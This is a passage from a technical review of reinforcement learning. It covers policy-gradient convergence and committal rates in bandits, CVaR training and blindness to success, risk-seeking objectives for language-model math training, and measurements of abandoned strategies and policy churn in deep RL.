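Chung and colleagues prove that, for the two-armed bandit, the plain policy gradient converges to the better arm with any baseline. Its updates shrink as the policy becomes deterministic, so the policy can still choose the other arm. In experiments with three arms, however, some runs with a low baseline had not found the best arm when training ended.

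Another solution is to sample actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, then reweight the rewards to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, even if the rewards are noisy. The separate policy may explore less over time, but the probability it gives each action must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. The proof works because the agent's current preferences no longer determine which actions it tries.

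### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues turned the idea of commitment into a number. Suppose an agent samples the same action a at every update, and let πₜ(a) be that action's probability after t updates. The committal rate κ(a) is the largest power of t at which the total probability of all other actions shrinks:

κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : t^α (1 − πₜ(a)) stays bounded as t grows}

If the other actions' total probability shrinks like 1/t, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite, and if it never approaches zero, the rate is 0.

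Their main theorem is that an algorithm cannot be certain to converge to the best action if its committal rate for any worse action a is above 1. Two examples show why. If the other actions have a total probability of 1/(t + 1) at round t, the chance that the agent samples only a for the first T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero as T grows. If their total probability is 1/(t + 1)², that chance stays above one half however large T is.

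The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1 for every action with a positive reward. The natural gradient without a baseline and a method that divides each gradient by its length both have infinite rates. These two methods converge exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients each has a positive probability of converging to a worse action.

The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm that never updates its policy has a committal rate of 0 and learns nothing. Natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward also has a rate of 0 for every action. Each update lowers the probability of the action the agent has just taken, so the policy keeps changing without converging.

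#### Speed or certainty

Mei and colleagues then prove a trade-off for algorithms that learn only from their own samples and have no outside information about which action is best. If such an algorithm has a chance of converging faster than 1/t, it also has a positive probability of failing to reach the best action.

The theorem has two conditions. The algorithm must commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one worse action, which represents a lack of outside information. Also, sampling the best action every time must give it at least as high a probability as any other sequence of samples would.

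A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids the trade-off between speed and certainty. The algorithm then commits to the best action exponentially fast and never commits to a worse one. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the best action's reward is, which is much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

A more practical solution is to train several agents independently and keep the best. If 22% of runs fail, as in the two-armed test with the largest step size, three independent runs will all fail only about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues describe PPO as based on the natural gradient, and they think the trade-off also explains why practical methods like it give very different results with different random seeds. Their explanation is plausible, but they leave open how PPO's limits on each update affect it.

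All of these results assume noiseless rewards, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. The only randomness is in which action the agent samples, so an agent may fail to learn the best action even when trying each action once would be enough to rank them all.

### Noisy rewards and large steps

When rewards are noisy, a good action can by chance return a reward below the baseline, and the update then makes that action less probable. Unlucky rewards affected the value-based learners in a similar way. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural gradient can still be certain to converge to the best action, at a rate of 1/t, if the baseline is the policy's mean reward.

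This baseline helps because it changes with the policy. If the agent presses silver almost every time, the baseline is close to 0.7. Further rewards of 0.7 then barely change the policy, while a reward of 1 still counts as +0.3. The baseline works by making the updates less committal. Reduced variance cannot explain the result, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. However, the proof uses the true mean reward as the baseline and a step size that shrinks over time and depends on the true means. A real agent would have to estimate these means.

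The plain gradient can converge to the best action without a baseline or a shrinking step size. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence at a rate of 1/t if the constant step size is small enough for the particular problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that with noisy, bounded rewards, the plain gradient converges to the best action with probability one at any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same mean reward.

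The proof relies on a factor of 1 − π(a) in the update to the sampled action's score. As the action's probability approaches one, this factor approaches zero, so further rewards change the score less and less. The agent therefore cannot take a single action forever. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to policies that calculate scores from features of the actions, under additional assumptions and with a suitable step size.

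These guarantees describe behavior in the limit, which an agent can take a very long time to approach. Suppose an agent with two actions and no baseline keeps taking the worse one, which always gives a reward of 1. After t updates, the probability of the better action is roughly 1/(2ηt), where η is the step size. With a step size of 1, an agent that has taken only the worse action for 100 updates has about a 10% chance of still not having tried the better one by update 10,000. With a step size of 2, the chance is about 32%.

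#### The cost of waiting

Later work measures this loss as regret, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than if it had always taken the best action. Mistakes become very rare if regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate if regret grows in proportion to that number.

In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) find a sharp threshold for the step size with two arms, which depends on the difference between the two mean rewards. Regret is logarithmic in every case below the threshold, but can grow as a power of the number of rounds above it. They also find a gap in an earlier proof that small steps give logarithmic regret. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) thinks the corrected argument probably gives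 a power of the logarithm instead.

Large steps become riskier as the number of arms grows. Lattimore uses the work of Baudry and colleagues to show that with k arms, a step size above 3 log 3/(k − 1) can make regret grow at least as fast as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. With 101 arms, that threshold is 0.033.

Lattimore also proves a guarantee for runs of a fixed length n, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the smallest gap between the best mean and a worse one is Δ_min and the largest is Δ_max, regret grows only slowly with n as long as

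η ≤ Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(nk))

For three arms with means of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a run of 10,000 rounds, this allows a step size of about 0.00007. At that step size, no score can change by more than about 0.7 over the whole run, so the agent would barely learn. The guarantee is useful only in much longer runs.

The true limit on the step size may be less strict, but Lattimore doubts that its dependence on the smallest gap can be much looser. The evidence comes from *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), which studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm. In the difficult case, rewards are noisy, with a mean of 1 for the best arm, 1 − Δ for the second and 0 for every other arm. This is the gold, silver and blank machine with extra blanks. If the step size is a large enough multiple of Δ², regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even in long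 runs. Gold and silver both gain probability from the blanks at first, and if the steps are too large, chance can put silver far ahead before the agent has had time to tell the two apart.

The danger is therefore greatest early in training. Lattimore suggests that the step size could increase later, once the best action's score is safely ahead, but the agent cannot observe this because it does not know which action is best. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also studies the continuous-time version and uses the same kind of mathematical tool to analyse ordinary discrete updates.

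### Caution without risk

Gold and silver each give a fixed reward, so neither is riskier than the other. An agent that once received 1 from gold and now always presses silver seems to have settled for a safe, moderate reward, but no attitude to variance can explain its choice.

A researcher could separate this failure from the hot stove effect by changing the spread of gold's rewards while keeping their mean at 1. A wider spread makes a value-based learner more likely to underestimate gold and avoid it. The spread doesn't affect exact policy-gradient updates, which depend only on the mean rewards. It does affect sampled updates, but they can lose gold even when the spread is zero.

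The same updates can also make an agent look risk-seeking. Suppose silver gives a reward of 7 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its mean reward is still 0.7, so every exact update is the same as before, and gold's probability still falls from 1% to 0.94%. The agent now appears to give up a certain reward of 1 for a gamble with a lower average. In both versions, silver gains because the agent already presses it often, and its risk has no effect.

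## Experiments that set the risk attitude in the objective

The learners so far maximised the mean reward, so any caution they showed came from how they learned. A designer can also build a risk attitude into the objective. In experiments, agents trained to be risk-averse have lost strategies that rank highest under their own objective, and risk-seeking training has kept agents from losing a best action whose reward never varies. Neither result follows from the expectation that a risk-averse agent gives up variable strategies and a risk-seeking one keeps them.

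### Learning only from the worst episodes

The risk-averse experiments mostly use CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

Here q(u) is the u-quantile, the level that a fraction u of returns do not exceed. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α makes the objective more cautious. In the maze with the door and the vault, at p = 0.15, the worst 5% of vault visits all yield no reward, so the vault's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0, while the door's is 10. An agent with this objective is right to leave the vault, and the same holds for any α below about 0.94.

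The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR runs a batch of N episodes, finds the return q̂ that marks off the worst fraction α, and changes the policy in the direction

(1/αN) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] (Rᵢ − q̂) ∇ log π(episode i)

The last factor is the direction that makes episode i more probable. The indicator 1[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for the rest. Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive for the worst episodes, so the method can only make them less probable. A successful episode has a weight of zero, however high its return. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem blindness to success.

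Their main example is the Guarded Maze, where an agent can reach a target worth 16 points by a short path or a long one. The agent loses one point per step, up to a maximum of 32. In 20% of episodes a guard watches the short path, and an agent that crosses it loses a random number of points, 32 on average. Over all episodes, this penalty averages 6.4 points per crossing. The agent loses more than that to the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher mean return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the guard's penalty averages about 76 points, so the long path is much better by CVaR at α = 0.05.

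An agent that wanders until its time runs out gets −32. A large toll is worse, so the method makes crossings rarer until the worst 20 episodes in a batch of 400 all return exactly −32. The cut-off q̂ is then also −32, so Rᵢ − q̂ is zero for those 20 episodes. Better episodes always have a weight of zero, so the update is zero and the policy stops changing.

Greenberg and colleagues call this flat stretch of identical worst returns a tail barrier. If it covers a fraction w of episodes, with w greater than α, they prove that the probability of getting past it within n updates is at most

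n exp(−2N(w − α)²)

The proof starts from a single batch, in which the learner uses a better episode only if there are too few barrier episodes to fill the batch's worst fraction α. Otherwise the update is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch is a fresh draw from the same distribution. With w = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the chance of escape within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

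For narrow barriers, the bound is too loose to be useful. At w = 0.10, it exceeds 1 after eight updates. But in the Guarded Maze, as many as 90% of episodes had the same low return. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, could in principle keep the policy moving, but it wasn't enough here because the earlier updates had created the barrier.

The agent had found the long path and, in some batches, took it in up to half of the episodes. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so none contributed to an update, and the agent failed to learn the path.

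The failure comes from the learning algorithm, because the CVaR objective ranks the long path first. An episode that reaches the target by the long path returns at least −16, while doing nothing returns −32. An observer could easily mistake the result for extreme caution, since doing nothing still ranks above the short path, whose worst 5% of episodes average below −60.

The same method also did badly in two less artificial tasks. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds without colliding. At α = 0.01, standard CVaR training produced an agent that stayed too far behind the leader and had a worse CVaR than an agent trained ordinarily to maximize mean return. In the second task, the agent allocated servers to handle user requests. Standard CVaR training led it to run eight servers at all times, while ordinary training led it to run four by default and handle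 rare peaks in demand poorly.

### Starting neutral and tightening later

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy starts with the mean and becomes more risk-averse during training. At update m of M, it replaces α with

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(0.8M))

In a run of 250 updates, α′ is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches its target of 0.05 at update 200. The update can include successful episodes while α′ is larger than the tail barrier.

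On its own, this schedule failed in the Guarded Maze. The agent learned the short path, which has the highest mean return, and did not switch when the objective became more risk-averse. Starting from a policy already trained on mean return caused the same problem.

The full method adds a sampler that learns which conditions lead to low returns and generates more of them. In the maze, it generates more guards and higher tolls, so the agent gets more evidence against the short path early in training. Training with the sampler alone still suffered from blindness to success, but the full method learned the long path. It also reduced the CVaR cost in the driving game by 28% and learned to run five servers by default and more at peak times.

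It is less clear how the sampler keeps the agent cautious. The method reweights episodes to correct for the harder conditions, and a complete correction would cancel the sampler's effect on the average update. But the method limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so some of the extra emphasis on bad conditions may remain. The sampler also requires control over the training environment, which designers have in most simulations but often lack elsewhere.

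*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids that requirement by combining two policies. One is risk-neutral and maximises the mean return, while the other is adjustable. A learned weight determines how often the agent uses each policy in each situation. In a similar maze, the agent needed the adjustable policy mainly near the start, where the safe and risky paths divide. After that, the risk-neutral policy could take the agent to the goal, which removed the flat tail.

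This method works best when risk-averse and risk-neutral agents should act alike in most situations. The maze experiment also used a risk-neutral policy supplied in advance. In harder tasks, the method learns that policy from stored episodes during training, because Luo and colleagues found that adding a fully trained risk-neutral network often produced a worse risk-averse policy.

### Using quantiles to learn from success

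*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) keeps the CVaR objective but adds another way to estimate how to improve it. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so a learner can also raise it by raising those quantiles. The method trains a network to predict the quantiles of the remaining return from each situation, and this training can use every episode.

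At each step of an episode, the method uses the rewards so far to work out which quantile u matters. In the simplest version, an action gets a credit of u if the outcome is at least as good as the predicted u-quantile and u − 1 if it is worse. At u = 0.1, these credits are +0.1 and −0.9, which average to zero if the outcome falls short 10% of the time. A successful trip along the long path can therefore make that path more likely, even though the standard CVaR update would ignore the trip. The algorithm adds this update to the standard one.

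Luo and Delage tested this on a maze where one square on the short path gave a very noisy reward. Each update used 20 episodes with α = 0.1, so standard CVaR training learned from only about two of them and failed to find a reasonable policy. The new method quickly settled on the long path. Another method, which caps high returns, also learned to reach the goal but took the short path in some of its ten runs.

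They also modified a lunar-landing task so that the right side of the ground added zero-mean noise to the reward. Landing on the left therefore reduced risk without lowering the mean. Of the methods they compared, only theirs landed on the left almost every time. In a pole-balancing task, standard CVaR training learned to avoid a noisy region, but slowly, while the new method avoided it and earned high returns. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile update always converges to the best policy, so the evidence that it overcomes blindness to success is experimental.

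### When a pessimistic critic makes the agent cautious

Designers can also make an agent risk-averse while trying to correct overestimated action values. Many algorithms train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimates, including those the critic overestimates. The critic then uses the values of those actions to update its other estimates, which spreads the error. A common remedy is to make the critic pessimistic by subtracting some measure of uncertainty from its estimates.

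Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, trains a critic to predict both a mean value μ and a standard deviation σ for each action. Leaving out a bonus for randomness in the policy, its learning target is

reward + γ(μ − λσ)

where γ discounts future rewards, λ sets the amount of pessimism, and μ and σ belong to the next action. The policy also learns to maximise μ − λσ. The standard deviation includes randomness in rewards and in what happens next, as well as variation caused by changes to the policy during training.

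Accurate estimates for the vault at p = 0.15 would be a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 35.7. Any λ above 0.14 would therefore make the agent prefer the door's certain 10 coins, however often it had visited the vault. The designer wanted only to stop the critic from overestimating values, but the agent ends up penalizing variance.

Özalp illustrates the effect with a simulated object that must reach a target. The direct route crosses a danger zone with a small chance of a large penalty, and agents with a higher λ were more likely to go around it. The experiment used one training run for each setting, so it is only a qualitative demonstration.

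On standard benchmarks, the best amount of pessimism seems to depend on the task. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the final score from 1,132 to 3,364 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but reduced it from 266 to −78 on a lunar-landing task with strong wind and turbulence. Özalp attributes low scores at high λ to the critic underestimating values, and suggests that too much pessimism may also discourage exploration. A fall in score could therefore come from a learned aversion to variable outcomes, poor value estimates or both.

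### Giving rare successes more weight

A risk-seeking objective can help an agent keep a high-reward action that ordinary training would lose. One example is the exponential objective from the maze, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with a positive β. As β grows, it approaches the best possible reward. Jiang and colleagues derive its policy gradient, in which the reward minus the mean gives way to a new advantage, the factor that multiplies each action's update:

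A(a) = (1/β) [exp(βr(a)) / E[exp(βr)] − 1]

On the machine with the gold, silver and blank buttons (rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0), the policy pressed them 1%, 80% and 19% of the time, and an ordinary update made gold less probable. Exact updates from that same policy have these effects per unit of step size:

| β | Gold's advantage | Change in gold's log-probability | Change in silver's log-probability |
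|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.43 | −0.058 | +0.041 |
| 4 | 0.73 | −0.014 | +0.016 |
| 8 | 1.39 | +0.010 | +0.006 |
| 20 | 4.12 | +0.068 | −0.005 |
| 64 | 1.55 | +0.026 | −0.002 |

At β = 8, gold's advantage is more than 100 times silver's, which is enough to make up for how rarely the agent presses it. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always makes the best action more probable. Their proof uses the condition

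β ≥ (1/Δ) log(1/π*)

where Δ is the gap between the two highest rewards and π* is the best action's current probability. Above this level, every other action has a negative advantage. For this machine, the condition gives a β of about 15, although gold already gains at 8.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that, past some point, a larger β makes the gain smaller. Gold's advantage is at most (1/π* − 1)/β, or 99/β in this example, so once β is large enough for gold to dominate the average, raising β further mostly shrinks the update.

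In the 100-armed bandit experiment, only policies with a β of 4 or more escaped the arm worth 0.6 and found the one worth 1, but raising β too far slowed them down.

Rewards in both bandits are deterministic. Always choosing the best arm is therefore optimal for every value of β, including zero, and the risk-seeking objective changes only how the agent learns. It can't help until the agent samples the best arm. If the agent chooses gold with a probability of 1%, about 85% of batches of 16 presses contain no gold. In those batches silver is the best action sampled, and the update favours it.

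### Tests on mathematics problems

Jiang and colleagues applied the same advantage formula to language models learning to solve mathematics problems. They started from GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They reported pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

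With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a positive β shifts training toward hard questions by giving more weight to rare successes and less to occasional errors. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 0.94 when training maximizes mean reward and 2.14 at β = 2. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the one mistake has an advantage of −0.94 when training maximizes mean reward but only −0.43 at β = 2.

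The averages over six benchmarks, at β = 2, were as follows:

| Model and training set | GRPO pass@1 | Risk-seeking pass@1 | GRPO pass@32 | Risk-seeking pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 24.5% | 26.4% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 23.7% | 24.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% |
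| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training also improved two other models on some benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 rose from 7.5% to 12.2% and its pass@32 from 25.0% to 33.7%. On the easier MATH500 set, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@32 rose from 78.4% to 83.8%, but the model had scored 89.6% before any reinforcement learning, so risk-seeking training reduced its loss of diverse solutions but did not prevent it.

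The pass@32 gains are fairly consistent, but the pass@1 gains are small. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. Solving one more problem in a set of 30 raises that set's score by 3.3 points and the six-benchmark average by about 0.6.

Results on individual problems fit the explanation that risk-seeking training puts more weight on rare successes. Jiang and colleagues compared the GRPO and risk-seeking versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the five smaller benchmarks. On about 8% of problems, the GRPO version never succeeded and the risk-seeking version succeeded up to 40% of the time, while the reverse was true on 3%. But on another 3%, the GRPO version always succeeded and the risk-seeking version did so less reliably, compared with 1% in the opposite direction.

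With higher values of β, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but average reward rose more slowly. Jiang and colleagues found β = 2 to be a good compromise. They also tried lowering β during training, switching to the mean after an initial phase, and using larger values for harder questions. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2, so the experiments don't show a benefit from starting with a risk-seeking objective to find good strategies and later returning to the mean to use them reliably.

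### Other objectives that favour the best outcomes

Best-of-k objectives maximise the expected reward of the best of k attempts. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The derivative with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), multiplies the usual update. With k = 4, this factor is 3.3 at p = 1/16 and only 0.06 at p = 3/4. Training therefore almost stops improving the model on questions it already answers fairly well, which can limit pass@1.

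Jiang and colleagues compared their exponential objective with three methods that target pass@k. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the deepmath103k training set, a method by Mahdavi and colleagues reached a pass@32 of 51.0% and one by Chen and colleagues reached 49.8%, both above the exponential objective's 48.3%. The exponential objective had a higher pass@1, 28.6% compared with 26.2% and 26.3%. The better method therefore depends on whether the user can check several answers or must rely on one.

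The third method, by Walder and Karkhanis, credits an answer with the amount by which it raises the best reward in a group, averaged over many groups. The 1.5B model trained with this method had a pass@1 of 16.7%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO. The method never assigns a negative advantage, and Jiang and colleagues found that the model's answers quickly lost their variety. Low baselines similarly made bandit policies commit too early.

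Whereas CVaR averages the worst episodes, the top-quantile gradient, associated with Petersen and colleagues, averages the best fraction ε and weights each episode in it by how far its return exceeds the cut-off. With ε = 0.05 on the button machine, the cut-off is silver's reward of 0.7, so silver has a weight of zero and gold has a positive weight. Even a rare press of gold therefore makes gold more probable.

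But this objective can fail in the opposite way, because only the best episodes count. Suppose the agent presses gold 10% of the time and blank 90%. The best 5% of presses are all gold, so every weight is zero and learning stops. The agent has kept its best strategy but uses it in only one episode out of ten. This is acceptable if the designer wants a single good solution, such as a formula that fits a data set, and can save it as soon as it appears.

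Agents can also seek risk through distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of returns. An agent can then choose actions by an upper quantile of that distribution, or by its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues cite studies of games in which this kind of optimism encouraged exploration.

A bonus for the spread of rewards does not fade as the agent learns. The vault at p = 0.05 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 21.8, so an agent that values each option at its mean plus more than 0.23 standard deviations will keep choosing the vault over the door.

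### Chasing a lucky arm

When silver pays 7 one time in ten, its mean is still 0.7. At β = 8, the value that kept the agent from abandoning gold when rewards were fixed, the exponential objective gives silver a score of 6.7 and gold a score of 1. An agent that maximises this objective will abandon gold and lose 30% of its average reward. Silver scores higher than gold for any β above about 0.11.

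During training, a single lucky press can dominate a batch. If one of 16 presses gives a reward of 7, exp(8 × 7) makes up almost the whole average. The lucky press then has an advantage of 1.875, and each of the other 15 has an advantage of about −0.125, so a press of gold gets practically the same penalty as a press that gave no reward.

Updates that ignore negative advantages can favour an action that occasionally pays well over one with a higher mean reward, even when the designer intends to maximise the mean. Suppose the agent nearly always presses gold, so the baseline is close to 1. An ordinary update gives silver an average advantage of −0.3. If the update replaces negative advantages with zero, silver's average becomes +0.6, because its losses no longer offset its wins.

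This kind of clipping can still work well in practice. In *ReLU to the Rescue*, Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024) combined it with a form of random exploration and limits on the network's weights. Their method outperformed PPO and several other algorithms on simulated robot control. They proved that updates from positive advantages maximise a lower bound on the policy's value plus an extra term, and they limited the weights to keep that term small. The button example has no such safeguard, and all of its noise is in the rewards.

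Whether preferring silver is a mistake depends on whether the agent collects every reward or only the best one. If it collects every reward, ten presses of gold bring 10 and ten presses of silver bring 7 on average. If only the best of the ten presses counts, gold brings 1 and silver brings about 4.6 on average, because there is a 65% chance of at least one win.

Searching for a mathematical proof is closer to the second case, because a correct proof can be saved and remains correct even if the model rarely produces another. A trading program or a delivery robot is closer to the first, because a lucky result today does not cancel tomorrow's loss. Mathematics training can also reward luck if the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer. On a hard question, a risk-seeking update would then give the false success more weight than an ordinary update would.

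## Measurements of lost strategies in deep reinforcement learning

During training, agents with neural-network policies often have episodes with much higher returns than their learned policies get on average. They may be abandoning good strategies, or the better episodes may be luck.

### The best-experience gap

In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) investigates whether agents perform poorly because they never find good behaviour or because they fail to learn from it. The method compares the returns of the best episodes an agent generated in training with the average return of its learned policy. The difference is the best-experience gap.

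In a deterministic environment, Berseth uses the best episode of the run, because repeating its actions gives the same return. In environments with chance events, Berseth averages the top 5% of either all the agent's episodes or its recent ones. For an off-policy algorithm, the recent episodes are those in its replay buffer, the store of past experience it learns from.

To combine results from different tasks, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the best experience and the untrained policy:

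normalised gap = (B − A)/(B − A₀)

Here B is the average return of the best episodes, A is the learned policy's average return and A₀ is the untrained policy's. A gap of 0 means that the learned policy's average return equals that of the best episodes, and a gap of 1 means that the policy is no better than before training.

Berseth tested PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates action values with a neural network. Each setting had four training runs, and the tasks included Atari games, simplified versions called MinAtar, the survival game Craftax and simulated robots. The best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, the normalised gap was about 0.68, so the agents had covered about a third of the distance to their best experience.

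The gap varied a lot between tasks. PPO had almost no gap on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, the average return stayed near zero even though the agent kept producing episodes with much higher scores. On the harder tasks, more training did not close the gap.

Larger networks widened the gap between the best episodes and the average, as did random network distillation (RND), which gives agents a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. RND raised average returns, but it improved the best episodes more. Berseth concludes that agents often fail to learn from good experience, and that better exploration alone would leave much of this problem unsolved.

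### How much of the gap luck can explain

An agent's best return over many episodes is higher than its average return even when it has not lost any strategy. If a frozen policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of 100 episodes has an expected return of about 100, and the best of 10,000 has an expected return of about 127.

Averaging the top 5% of episodes reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In the same example, the top 5% average about 91, or 1.8 times the mean, however many episodes the agent runs and even though it has lost no strategy. The bias is larger when returns are skewed. If returns follow an exponential distribution, the top 5% average four times the mean, which gives a normalised gap of 0.75 when the untrained policy scores zero. Game scores can be skewed like this because an agent that survives longer keeps scoring.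 A ratio of two or three is therefore weak evidence of loss on its own.

Berseth recognises that the estimate may be too high and checks it in deterministic MinAtar games. The best single episode still scored higher than the top 5%, which scored higher than the learned policy. Luck in the environment can't explain this, because the same actions would earn the same return again. But the agent still makes random choices, so it may have found a good sequence of actions once and never learned to repeat it. That would be a failure to learn from success rather than the loss of an established strategy.

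Random actions also lower the policy's average. When Berseth turned them off, DQN's policy for MinAtar Breakout came close to the top 5% of its experience, so exploration noise seems to explain most of the gap in that game. But a large gap remained in deterministic MinAtar Space Invaders even without random actions, as Berseth shows in a summary post.

On the five Atari games, the gap was about the same whether Berseth measured it against the agents' best all-time episodes or their best recent ones. If the agents had abandoned their best strategies long before, their best recent episodes should have been worse than their all-time best. They seem instead to have kept producing good episodes, but not reliably.

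The RND result has a similar weakness. An exploration bonus makes behaviour more varied, which can raise the scores of the best episodes faster than the average score. It also gives the agent something to maximise besides the score.

A simple control would be to freeze the final policy, run it for many episodes with the same exploration settings, and take the top 5% of those episodes. If they are as good as the top 5% from training, the spread of returns is enough to explain the gap.

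### Re-running saved policies

A more direct test of abandonment is to re-run a saved early copy of the policy alongside the final one. The number of episodes this takes depends on the standard deviation of returns, σ, and on the smallest difference in mean return worth detecting, δ. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, each policy needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 40 and the difference is 5, this comes to about 1,000 episodes per policy. A difference of 2.5 would need about 4,000.

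Comparing the final policy with an earlier, higher-scoring one requires new episodes, because choosing the earlier policy for its high score favours policies that scored well by chance. Suppose a researcher saves 50 equally good policies and scores each by its average over ten episodes, where episode scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. The highest of these averages will typically be about 28 points above the true mean, so the final policy will appear to have lost about 28 points even though it is just as good.

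The early and final policies should also use the same exploration settings. If only the final policy takes random actions, the early one may look better for that reason alone. The comparison covers only one training run, so measuring how often agents lose strategies requires repeating it across many runs.

### Policy churn

Re-running saved policies can confirm that an agent has lost a strategy, but not why. One possible cause is that the network uses the same weights across situations, so an update made for one situation can change behaviour in unrelated ones.

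Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the share of situations in which a single update to a value-based agent changed the action with the highest estimated value. On 15 Atari games, the share averaged about 9% for Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure is about one.

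At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each situation. Most of these changes do little harm. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update after performance had levelled off. The choice of action often makes no difference, such as when the character is falling or when two routes lead to the same place. Churn includes these harmless changes, so an agent can have a lot of it without losing any strategy.

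To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN agents for 50 million frames, then changed one part of the learning process at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of training data, and also when they trained the network to predict actual returns, so its targets no longer depended on its own changing estimates. It fell sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, which left a linear model. In a separate test, an algorithm that widens the difference between the top two action values also reduced churn, as one would expect if many of the changes are between actions with nearly equal estimates.

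Schaul and colleagues propose that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every situation. Their evidence for the network's role is strong. They list several possible sources of noise, including small batches and noisy targets, but do not single out variable rewards. The Atari games they used are nearly deterministic, so churn can be high even when the environment adds very little randomness.

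Churn also helps agents explore. Many Double DQN agents still learned well when the researchers turned off random actions after an initial period. Performance collapsed in most games only when the agents also chose actions with an old copy of the network, refreshed every 120,000 frames. Reducing churn to protect a good strategy could therefore make it harder for an agent to return to one it has abandoned.

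An earlier experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues, which Schaul and colleagues discuss, comes closer to showing real loss. In it, a copy of a high-performing agent kept training on data from the original, whose policy no longer changed. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed. The hot stove effect can't explain this, because the copy's choices didn't affect the data it received. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is part of the explanation. Normally, an agent that starts to overvalue an action tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate, but the copy couldn't test its estimates this way.

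### When one update breaks a good policy

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how a single update changes a policy's return, whereas churn measures changes in its actions. They trained simulated robots with PPO and two off-policy methods, soft actor-critic and TD3, and saved 200 policies from each algorithm. They then made 1,000 separate updates to each policy, starting from the saved version each time and using a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy for up to 1,000 time steps.

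The policies and the physics were deterministic, and every test started from the same position. A given policy therefore always earned the same return, and any difference between the 1,000 results came from the update.

To measure sudden failures, Rahn and colleagues used the left-tail probability, where Y is the return after one update:

P[0 ≤ Y < ½ mode(Y)]

This measure is the chance that one update produces a return less than half the mode, the most common return. It was about 10% for some policies, while others with similar average returns almost never failed. Of two policies compared for Hopper, the one-legged robot, one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, and the other had an upright gait that could be slower but was very stable.

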